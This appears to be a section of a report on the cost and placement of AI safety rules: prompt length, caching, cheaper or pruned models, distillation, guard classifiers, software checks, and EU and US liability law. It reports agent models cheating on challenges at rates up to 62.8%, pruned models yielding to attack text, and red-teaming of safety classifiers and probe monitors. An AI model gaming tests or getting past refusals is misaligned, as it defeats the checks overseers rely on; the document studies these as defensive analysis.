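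The table lists seven of the 20 models Gray Swan tested, alongside their input prices. The figures for Fable, Opus and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | 0.8% |
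| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | 62.8% |

Cheaper models tended to cheat more. The rank correlation between price and cheating is about −0.74, where −1 means a cheaper model always cheated more. With only seven models, this correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

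The cheating rate seems to depend more on which company made the model than on the model's price. Moving from Astra to Sol cuts the input price by three-quarters and barely changes the cheating rate. Moving from Fable to Opus halves the price and leaves the rate unchanged. Cheating rises steeply as the price falls only among Google's three models, and the cheapest of those is from an older generation. That model will cost as much as Gemini 4 Hydrogen when its promotional price ends, but there's no reason to expect it to cheat less.

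Sol also did better than Neon, which costs 50% more, on Gray Swan's tests of resistance to misuse. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 2.3% of the time on Sol and 5.7% on Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 3.3% and 6.2%.

Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had among the highest cheating rates, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more. A deployer who avoided open-weight models for safety reasons and chose Gemini 3.8 Flash for its price would have got the highest cheating rate of the models named here.

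In another counter-example, CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. A deployer who switched from that model to DeepSeek could have paid more for an agent that was easier to hijack. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that CAISI compared DeepSeek with a smaller American model and acknowledged limits to the comparison.

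A small model can also be safer when a company trains it for one job. Salesforce's *How We Cut Inference Spend by Right-Sizing Our Models* describes replacing a general model with a tuned version of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B for sorting customers' requests. Accuracy on safety topics rose from 95% to 99%, and the share of conversations that drifted off topic fell from about 20% to 10%. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and Salesforce still uses a leading general model for the main reasoning. Salesforce also had data from millions of past jobs to train on, which a small company would not have.

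### Compressed copies of the same model

A host can cut its costs by compressing a model so that it needs less memory or computing. Quantization stores the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with less precision. Salesforce's sorting model, for example, is quantized. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the two methods on small Llama models. One pruning method, Wanda, gives each weight a score:

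score = |W| × ‖X‖

W is the weight, and ‖X‖ is the size of the inputs it multiplies, measured on a sample of text. The software then removes the lowest-scoring weights, in this case half of them. If the sample contains no harmful requests, weights that matter mainly for refusing may get low scores.

The table shows how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests, first in plain form and then with added text designed to defeat refusals.

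| Model | Plain requests | With added attack text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 2, Wanda with ordinary sample text | 17% | 24% |
| Llama 2, Wanda with harmful requests in the sample | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 2, smallest weights removed | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3, original | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3, Wanda with ordinary sample text | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 3, Wanda with harmful requests in the sample | 1% | 4% |

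Models pruned with Wanda using ordinary sample text became much easier to attack but still refused most direct requests, so testing only with direct requests would have revealed little of the damage. Choosing better sample text avoided much of it. The test used 100 requests and counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, so differences of a few points mean little.

Earlier research had found quantized models safer than pruned ones, and Chhabra and Khalili looked inside the models for the reason. They located an internal refusal signal by subtracting a model's average activity on harmless requests from its average activity on harmful ones. Quantization left the signal in the same place in all four cases they tried, while pruning moved it in four out of five. The signal's movement can't be the whole explanation, because the fifth model, Llama 3 pruned with ordinary text,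 became easier to attack even though its signal stayed in place.

Quantizing a model therefore seems less risky for a deployer than pruning it, and is probably a smaller change than switching to a different model. But the experiment used old models and tested refusals learned in training. A quantized model might still refuse to help with a crime but be worse at following the deployer's $200 refund limit.

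### Spending the savings on more safety text

A cheaper model may need longer instructions, but each token costs less. Cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens on Opus and $0.01 on Haiku, so the shop could send a 40,000-token specification to Haiku for the same price as sending its 2,000-token one to Opus.

In the earlier illustration of a deployer's choice, the harm that remains on each call is t × p ÷ f. With the same borne share (f), a model that needs more text (a higher t) can still leave less harm if its tokens are cheap enough (a lower p). Suppose Haiku needed twice as much text as Opus for the same effect, so that t was 1,000 instead of 500. The deployer would keep about 6,900 safety tokens instead of 2,300, but they would cost $69 per million calls instead of $460. The remaining harm would fall from $500 to $50 per million calls.

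This result assumes that enough text can prevent almost any failure, which is doubtful. Kouremetis' strictest prompt reduced cheating on average, but eight of the 22 models still passed challenges by cheating. Eliav's tests showed that models also follow long lists of rules less reliably than short ones. If Haiku 5.5 ignored the shop's rules in 2% of the cases where they mattered, however long the text, there would still be at least $1,000 of harm per million calls, twice as much as on Opus.

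Even then, switching could be worthwhile overall. If the deployer cached all of its input and each reply had 500 tokens, moving from Opus to Haiku would save about $11,300 per million calls. In this example, the saving would outweigh the extra harm to everyone unless Haiku ignored the rules more than about 23% of the time. But a deployer that bore only 20% of the harm would save money by switching even if Haiku ignored the rules every time. Customers could then have almost no protection even though the deployer kept its whole specification in the prompt.

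## Replacing safety text with training or separate classifiers

A deployer can also delete a rule from the prompt without losing protection if the same rule is built into the model's training, a guard classifier or ordinary software. If the hypothetical shop's refund software already rejects unapproved refunds above $200, the assistant can't break that limit even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

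### Training rules into the model

Askell and colleagues introduced the basic method, context distillation, to get the effect of their 4,600-word prompt without sending it. They trained the model to minimise

D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt and X is text from a large general collection. The original model, p₀, predicts the text with the prompt in its context, and the model in training, p_θ, predicts it without the prompt. D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. Training reduces this difference, which pushes the model to behave as if the prompt were there.

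Training a model on the prompt's own text has a different effect from giving it the prompt. Askell and colleagues give the example of a prompt that counts from 1 to 63. A model given this prompt predicts 64 next, but a model trained on it doesn't, because training changes what text the model predicts in general. Distillation matched the prompt on many of their tests but not all. People who compared the distilled and prompted versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence of a small loss.

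OpenAI later used a related method for written safety rules, described in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). A reasoning model first answers questions with the relevant safety rules in its system prompt, and refers to them in its reasoning. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining text. Finally, a second model with access to the rules scores new answers, and the first model is trained on those scores. The resulting model, o1, did better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. This training covers the provider's rules but not the shop's.

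*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a student model on answers it writes itself. The student answers without the prompt, and a teacher model given the prompt rates each token the student chose. The student therefore learns to correct its own mistakes instead of copying answers it might never have written. Ye and colleagues tried this with a safety prompt for recognising hateful and offensive posts. The table shows the percentage of posts that three small models labelled correctly.

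| Model | No prompt | Prompt in view | Older distillation | Student's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The trained models beat the prompted ones in every row. The test had only 500 posts, so a gap of two or three points could be due to chance. It also measured how well the models judged text, which is different from obeying a company's rules while serving a customer.

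### Long company policies

*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* addresses a problem closer to the shop's. Its researchers, some of them at Amazon, wrote artificial policies full of nested if-then rules and trained models to apply them with only a short label for each policy in the prompt. The training material included paraphrases of the policies, questions about them, simulated cases and thousands of worked examples. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B completed its tasks correctly.

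| Depth of if-then rules | Policy in the prompt | Trained, 5,000 examples | Trained, 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 53% | 27% | 47% |

With enough examples, training kept most of the compliance that the prompt achieved, but never quite all of it. The older Qwen2.5-32B, however, succeeded on the hardest policy 1% of the time with the text in its prompt and 85% after training, so a model that can barely use a long policy has much more to gain from training.

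On τ-bench, an existing test of customer-service agents, the researchers had only 282 worked examples. Training shortened the input by 34.8%, and the success rate rose from 26.96% to 28.70%. That increase appears to be two tasks out of 115, so it shows at most that the shorter input did no obvious harm.

Changing a trained policy is much harder than changing a prompt. The trained Qwen3-32B succeeded 25% of the time when new rules replaced part of the hardest policy, and 5% of the time when they replaced all of it. The untrained model succeeded 53% of the time with the policy in its prompt. If the shop lowered its refund limit to $100 and stated the change in the prompt, a model trained on the old limit might keep approving $150 refunds.

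Other training methods handle changes better. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on their decision-tree policies, with an added stage of learning by trial and error. Its accuracy on the hardest text-only policies rose from 13% with the policy in the prompt before training to 78% without it afterward. With modified rules in the prompt, the trained model still got 59% right. But Claude 4 Sonnet, a much larger model, scored 90% on those policies from the prompt alone, so switching models would have helped more than training.

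Keeping the full policy in the prompt as a backup could make a trained model worse. One version of Wang and colleagues' model answered 66% of the text-only questions correctly without the policy and 35% with it, though this was still better than the untrained model. Training can also damage other abilities. With few training examples, the simpler methods Wang and colleagues tried made the model significantly worse at general reasoning, but their full method avoided this.

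As a compromise, deployers can train only the rules that rarely change into the model. *SkillCore* (2026) does this with an agent's skills, building general procedures into the model and supplying task-specific ones at run time. The shop could train in a general habit of protecting addresses and leave the refund limit in the prompt.

### When training pays for itself

Training saves money only if the deployer makes enough calls to recover its cost:

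break-even calls = training cost ÷ saving per call

*CPU-ARC* (2026) uses the same formula for a system that pays once to build a cheap replacement for repeated model reasoning.

The computing can be fairly cheap. Ye and colleagues' runs on the safety prompt used at most 6,400 answers of up to 512 tokens each. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* used eight Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $580 a day at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. People's time may cost far more. Checking 30,000 examples at one minute each would take 500 hours and cost $20,000 at $40 an hour.

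The table shows how long the shop, which makes 2.4 million calls a month, would take to recover the $20,000 if that were the whole cost and training removed its entire 2,000-token specification.

| Model | Full input price | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.5 million calls, about a month | 50 million calls, 21 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100 million calls, 3.5 years | 1 billion calls, 35 years |

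Caching makes the break-even point for training 20 times as high on Opus and 10 times as high on Haiku, because training would remove text that caching already discounts. In tests of agents with long system prompts, *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching cut costs by 41% to 80%, mostly by making the system prompt cheaper.

The calculation favors training by assuming that the provider lets customers train its model and charges the same for the trained copy. The experiments on company policies used open-weight models, so they didn't need a provider's permission. The shop would also have to repeat the training whenever it moved to a new model, and few deployers are likely to keep one model for 21 months.

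Rule changes can eliminate the saving. If each change costs $5,000 in new examples, training and tests, the $960 a month that the shop saves on cached Opus covers one change about every five months. A shop that revised its rules every quarter would lose money even if the first round of training were free.

Training makes more financial sense for very long policies. At 50,000 tokens, the top of Wang and colleagues' estimated range, a policy costs one cent per cached call on Opus, so a $20,000 training run would pay for itself after two million calls. However, a policy that long would probably need more training examples.

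Shorter prompts can also save time. Wang and colleagues cut prompt tokens by up to 93.9% and the time spent processing the prompt by up to 85.7%. But *Silent and Costly* (2026) reports that caching can cut delays by up to 80%, so a deployer may get most of this time saving without training anything.

Researchers are trying to make the training faster. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that ordinary distillation needs a separate, slow training run for each new text, and replaces those runs with a single learned conversion. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) also reduces the time and memory each update needs, and calls safety prompts "prime candidates" for building into a model. If such methods prove reliable for safety rules, changing a trained rule could take almost as little time and computing power as editing a prompt.

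### How a guard classifier gets its policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to train a guard classifier. People label thousands of pieces of text as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns from these examples rather than from the written policy. It is fast and cheap to run, but changing the policy means training it again.

Other guards read the policy each time they run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight reasoning model that takes a written policy and the text to check, then returns a verdict with its reasons. The hosting company Groq's guide, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, puts the policy in the system message, with definitions, descriptions of what does and doesn't violate it, and a few examples. The guard returns a 1 or a 0, a category and a short explanation. The shop could change its refund limit by editing one number in the policy.

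This second kind of guard moves the safety text into another model's context, where the deployer may pay less per token. Long policies may cause problems there too. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, an online guide, says the model gives reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but that early testing favoured 400 to 600.

### What guards cost and how well they work

The extra computing that safety classifiers need can fall quickly. Anthropic's first version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary conversations in which the model refused to answer by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic puts the extra computing for the successor at about 1%.

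Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain where the savings came from. The new system starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe watches every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier. The two scores then determine the result:

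final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A probe adds little computation because it uses values the main model has already computed. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

They paid people to try to defeat each version and counted the serious weaknesses they found.

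| System | Computing, relative to the old system | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, separate checks on input and output | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

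The saving is much more certain than the improvement in safety. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system. At the old system's rate, they would have found about four, so chance could explain the difference. Still, the result does not suggest that the cheaper system is weaker.

Other research supports this approach. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. Retraining only the main model's last layer worked better than a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several studies in which a probe backed by a language model kept most of the language model's performance at little more than the cost of the probe alone.

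The shop can't easily build such a system itself. A probe works by reading the main model's internal numbers, so only the provider or someone hosting an open-weight model can add one. Anthropic's classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they wouldn't stop the assistant from revealing a customer's address.

A guard that reads policies could cover that rule, but its accuracy is uncertain. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, about the same as GPT-5's reasoning model at 43.2%. Because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, these scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies. With ten policies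 and independent errors, for example, a score of 46.3% would mean being right about each policy 93% of the time.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power on a similar internal tool. For some subjects, the company first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs closer review.

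Suppose the shop checked each of its 1.2 million monthly replies with a guard that cost the same per token as Haiku 5.5. If each check used the 2,000-token specification, 1,000 tokens of conversation and a 300-token answer, the guard would cost about $540 a month. Splitting the specification into four 500-token policies, closer to the recommended length, would raise this to $1,440 because the guard would process the conversation and generate an answer four times for each reply.

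With caching, the same specification costs the shop $960 a month in an Opus prompt and $48 in a Haiku prompt. Such a guard may therefore cost more than the text it replaces. It makes more sense as a second check on rules that stay in the prompt, because an assistant that had never seen the refund rule would keep promising refunds that the guard had to block.

The shop could instead run its own guard model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger model fits on a single H100. At the assumed $3 an hour, that chip would cost about $2,200 a month no matter how few messages the model checked, which is poor value for a small deployer.

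Handling false alarms may cost more than computing. The address rule matters in about 60 of the shop's 300,000 monthly conversations. A guard that wrongly blocked 0.05% of replies would block about 600 a month, and one that wrongly blocked 0.38% would block more than 4,500. If staff spent five minutes on each, the second guard would add about 330 more hours of work a month than the first.

Small deployers can get some general protection without paying for tokens. OpenAI has long offered developers a free moderation service that checks text for categories such as hate and self-harm. It also publishes safety policies for teenage users, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI says they cover subjects such as dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods, and that developers can adapt them. These policies could save a small company much of the fixed cost of writing rules, but the shop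 would still have to write its own policy on refunds and recalled heaters.

### Rules in ordinary software

Ordinary software can enforce some rules without a language model. The shop's refund tool can hold any refund over $200 until an employee approves it. The model needs to read only a short message saying that the refund is waiting. An email program can require the same approval before deleting anything.

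Software can also limit what the model knows. If the order-lookup tool returns a parcel's status without the delivery address, the assistant can't reveal that address to a former husband. The tool's result is also slightly shorter, so each call costs less. But the assistant can no longer tell a genuine customer where a parcel is going, unless the shop builds a separate way to confirm who is asking.

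Rules about what the assistant says are harder to write as code. Software can match a product number against a list of recalled heaters and add a warning to the lookup result, but it can't easily determine whether "you should be fine if you keep an eye on it" amounts to calling the heater safe. The shop would still need a prompt or a guard to handle replies like that.

Someone also has to turn the written policy into precise conditions. *PolicyBank* (2026) partly automates this step. It breaks ambiguous policy text into entries for individual tool actions, each stating when the rule applies and what it requires. After each task, a separate agent reviews what happened and corrects the entries. The agent doing the tasks consults these entries as a memory, so it could presumably still ignore one, whereas a block in the refund tool would stop the payment. But a developer could use the entries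 as a starting point for such blocks.

The main cost of enforcing the rule in software is the developer's time. If the refund check took two days to build at $800 a day, it would cost $1,600 once, and changing the limit later would take minutes. The time employees spend on approvals isn't an extra cost, because the written rule requires approval too. The check works only if employees read what they approve.

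### Comparing the options

The costs in this table use the shop's figures where they exist.

| Where the rule is | Cost per call | Cost of changing it | Company-specific rules | What an outsider could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.04 cents for the whole specification on cached Opus | An edit and new tests | Yes | The text, if the deployer shares it |
| Model's training | Almost nothing | New examples, training and tests | Only with the deployer's own training | Behaviour |
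| Guard trained on examples | About 1% more computing in Anthropic's latest system | New examples, training and tests | Only with suitable examples | Behaviour, and any published policy |
| Guard that reads a policy | About 0.05 cents per check at Haiku's price | An edit and new tests | Yes | The policy and the guard's reasons, if the deployer shares them |
| Ordinary software | Almost nothing | A developer's time | Yes, if software can recognise the action | The code, if the deployer shares it |

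The shop's refund limit clearly belongs in software. The address rule should also be in software as far as possible, with a copy in the prompt for addresses that customers mention themselves. The recall rule has to stay in the prompt, perhaps with a guard as backup. These changes would shorten the prompt and make customers safer.

An outsider who sees only a shop's prompts can't tell whether it deleted its refund limit or moved it into training or a separate classifier, since either change shortens the prompt. Training leaves the least to inspect. *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that updating a model's parameters leaves no explicit set of rules to examine or revise.

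Asking the trained model about its rules is an unreliable way to learn what they are. In the experiments with long company policies, Qwen3-32B's success on the hardest tasks rose from 16% to 47% as the number of worked examples grew from 1,000 to 30,000, but its score for answering questions about the policy fell from 59 to 13 out of 100. A guard model's stated reasons also need checking, since OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may contain invented policy.

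Auditors can test the product's behaviour wherever the rule is, but the results are more conclusive when the rule is in software. If the $200 refund limit is in software, an auditor who reads the code and requests refunds of $200 and $201 can be almost certain that it works. If the limit is in the prompt or the model's training, the assistant could pass 59 varied tests and still fail in up to 5% of such cases.

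## What markets, liability and regulation can do

Other people can influence a deployer's decision about safety text by making the text cheaper, making the deployer pay for more of the harm, reducing the fixed cost of writing and testing rules, or changing the defaults in the deployer's software. Most schemes that might do this are new or only proposed. No one has measured their effect on the rules deployers keep, so any assessment has to rely on prices, legal texts and experiments with models.

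### Cheaper or free safety text

The large providers already offer cache discounts, which have been growing without any law requiring them. If Anthropic halved the cache-read price on Opus 5.5 again, the hypothetical shop would save $480 a month on its 2,000-token specification. In the earlier illustration of a deployer's choice, the remaining harm would also halve, from $500 to $250 per million calls. A shop making a hundred calls a day would gain little, because it rarely gets the discount.

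Anthropic's caching guide encourages developers to use the discount for longer prompts, with extensive lists of instructions and 20 or more examples of good answers, where developers often include one or two. AWS recommends using as few tokens as possible. A deployer who reads both guides could reasonably conclude that length matters only for text that changes between requests.

A provider could go further and charge nothing for a standard set of safety rules. None of the price lists discussed earlier includes such an offer. The provider would publish the rules, store one processed copy for each model, and let every customer use it. Its software could check that the rules were unaltered, so deployers couldn't add their product descriptions to the free text.

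Providers would have to let organisations share a cache. Separate caches protect privacy, but sharing a cached public document would put little at risk, because a cache hit would reveal only that someone uses the standard rules. A bigger obstacle is that the standard rules would have to come before each deployer's own tool descriptions to be reusable, and Anthropic now puts the tool descriptions first.

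A shared cache would save a small deployer a modest amount. At 100 calls a day on Opus, a 2,000-token specification costs $292 a year at full price, and a shared cache at the normal read price would reduce that to about $15. Writing and testing the rules might cost $10,000, so free ready-written rules and test cases would help much more than free tokens. OpenAI's published policies for teenage users are an existing example of such rules.

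Deployers on a subscription or a per-minute fee, such as OpenAI's for its voice models, pay no direct charge for an extra rule, but a long specification may still use up part of a subscription's allowance.

### Defaults, disclosure and contracts

Agent software could, by default, restore standing rules word for word after every summary. This could protect the rules of deployers who have never thought about the problem. OpenClaw already has a limited version, but it is off by default. This remedy has stronger evidence than the other market responses because Chen tested it directly and found no violations on seven models.

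The running cost is tiny, but software makers have little commercial reason to add a protection that customers won't notice.

Some companies publish their system prompts, so outsiders can see when they remove a rule. Anthropic does this for its Claude chat assistants. xAI began publishing the prompts for its Grok chatbot in May 2025, after an unauthorised edit made Grok bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations. Publishing takes little effort, and it could make the deployer bear more of the harm from a bad change if journalists or customers react to it.

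A published prompt can be incomplete, however, as the much longer leaked Claude prompts suggest. The company may also have moved a missing rule into ordinary software. Readers would learn more if the company published test results with the prompt.

Business customers can negotiate for information that shoppers can't get. A retailer buying a support assistant could require the seller to give notice before changing the model and to repeat agreed tests afterwards. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), guidance from the law firm Reed Smith, advises companies to check who is responsible for safety-related software updates under their supplier contracts.

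Standard terms could make such contracts cheaper for small companies. The EU's AI Office may publish free, voluntary terms for contracts between the makers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the EU's main AI law.

Contracts and terms of service can also leave the loss with someone who had no say in the safety rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French news article, reports a warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. If the agent's maker had removed the instruction that limits spending to save tokens, the customer would bear any resulting loss unless she could recover the money from the maker.

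### Certification and insurance

Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how they manage AI, including how they assess and review risks. The standard sets requirements for a company's processes, so a certified company could still run an assistant that ignores its address rule. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a certificate, AIUC-1, that also involves testing how the agents behave. Certificates save buyers from checking every supplier themselves, but they add to the supplier's fixed costs.

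Insurance could give deployers a reason to keep a rule if the premium depended on test results. Keeping the 100-token address rule costs the shop $576 a year on cached Opus. If an insurer took more than $576 off the annual premium for passing a test of that rule, the shop would save money by keeping it. If the premium were the same with or without the rule, insurance would weaken the shop's reason to keep it.

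Some insurers would rather avoid these risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A deployer whose policy has such an exclusion must pay those claims itself. This gives a wealthy company good reason to be careful, but a company with few assets may fail to pay, as in Shavell's analysis.

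Since 2025, the Canadian company Armilla has sold insurance through the Lloyd's of London market that covers legal claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy could cover claims that arise when a safety instruction stops working after a model change. It is too early to know whether insured deployers have fewer accidents.

### Product liability in Europe

From December 9, 2026, a new EU law could make deployers pay for a much larger share of some harms. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8. The original text said after December 9, but a correction in May 2026 changed the date.

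The directive treats software as a product. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from an association of privacy professionals, says this includes AI systems and software that customers use online. A company can be a manufacturer if it develops a product, sells it under its own name, or develops it for its own use. The shop could therefore be the manufacturer of its assistant even though it rents the model.

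The law would affect the shop's three main rules differently:

- **Refund limit:** The directive doesn't cover the shop's own losses, and the shop already has every reason to prevent them.
- **Customers' addresses:** Revealing an address isn't covered in itself, although the customer may have a claim under data protection law. If her former husband then injured her, the injury would be a covered type of damage. Once she had shown that a defect in the assistant helped cause it, the shop couldn't reduce its liability by pointing out that he was also to blame.
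- **Recalled heaters:** A fire could cause injuries and property damage, which the directive covers. But its introduction says that information is not a product, so lawyers may dispute whether a wrong answer is a defect in the software or only bad information.

The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, but other laws can. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a bereavement discount.

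Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard concerns the outcome, so the shop could meet it with a very short prompt if its software prevented the dangerous behaviour.

Several provisions would still make deleting a useful rule risky. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that its product was safe at launch if a later software change within its control made it unsafe. This would probably apply to a shop that cut its recall rule or moved to a cheaper model.

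Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the victim shows that her claim is plausible. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, they presume that the product was defective. AWS advises teams to record the cost of every version of a prompt, so the shop's records might show that it deleted the recall rule to save $48 a month.

The company that supplied the model may also be liable, but it has a defence if the defect came from the design of the shop's product. The supplier could use this defence if the shop had deleted the recall rule, but it would be much weaker if the rule was in the prompt and the model didn't follow it. If both companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. If the shop pays, it could try to recover part of the amount from the supplier, unless their contract prevents this.

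If the shop uses a cheaper model, it might have nobody to share the cost with. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exclusion probably covers a hobbyist's modified copy of an open-weight model, but it may not cover an open-weight model from a company that also sells access to it.

Changing the share of harm a shop expects to bear can reverse its decision about a rule. Suppose the recall rule prevents a 1% annual chance of a $200,000 fire, which is $2,000 a year in expected harm to everyone combined. The rule costs the shop $576 a year on cached Opus, so keeping it saves the shop money only if the shop expects to bear at least 29% of the harm. If the directive raised that share from 10% to 60%, the shop would keep the rule instead of dropping it.

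The directive has less effect on companies that can't pay damages. It doesn't require manufacturers to buy insurance, and it allows but doesn't require countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies. By December 2030, the European Commission must report on the directive's effects, including whether companies can get product liability insurance.

Victims may also have to wait, because each country has to write the directive into its own law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three of the 27 member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had draft laws. Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an Austrian who builds software. Januschewsky argues that product liability will matter more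 than the AI Act to small companies that build their own software.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the familiar words "deployer" and "provider" differently. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system in their work, and a provider is a company that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A shop that built its own assistant could be both.

The Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. An ordinary shop's support assistant would normally fall outside that category. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must:

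- follow the instructions for use that come with the system
- assign competent people to oversee it
- monitor it, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them

These duties concern the deployer's process and don't prescribe any prompt text, but they could protect some safety rules indirectly. If a system's instructions required deployers to keep certain rules in the prompt, a deployer who deleted those rules would break the law.

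Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must also assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before its first use. The assessment has to describe the risks, the human oversight and the plan if something goes wrong. A deployer could complete it without adding any tokens to its prompt, though writing it may reveal that the prompt is missing a rule.

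The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the regulation, technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Systems already in use on those dates stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't clear whether switching to a new model or shortening the prompt would count. If switching models did count, a deployer might keep an old and less reliable one to avoid the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

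Some lighter duties already apply. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The shop can do that with a notice above the chat window, which uses no tokens. Deployers must also take steps to help their staff understand AI. The Omnibus weakened that duty because the earlier version particularly burdened smaller companies. *The EU AI Act* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, notes that national authorities gained their enforcement powers on August 2, but that a country can use them only after it has set up its authority.

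One part of the Omnibus mentions prompts directly. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

The introduction to the law lists "safe prompt design" and "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards, along with refusal training and filters. But safeguards count as adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A company could therefore comply without any safety instructions in its prompt, and even long instructions might not be enough.

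### State laws and public purchasing

California regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a relationship with the user. Senate Bill 243, as passed in October 2025, requires their operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services, and to publish details of it. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default tell the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and remind them to take a break.

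An operator could put the three-hour reminder in the system prompt, but the model might fail to give it in a long conversation. A timer in the app would be more reliable and would use no tokens. A guard classifier could also handle much of the suicide protocol.

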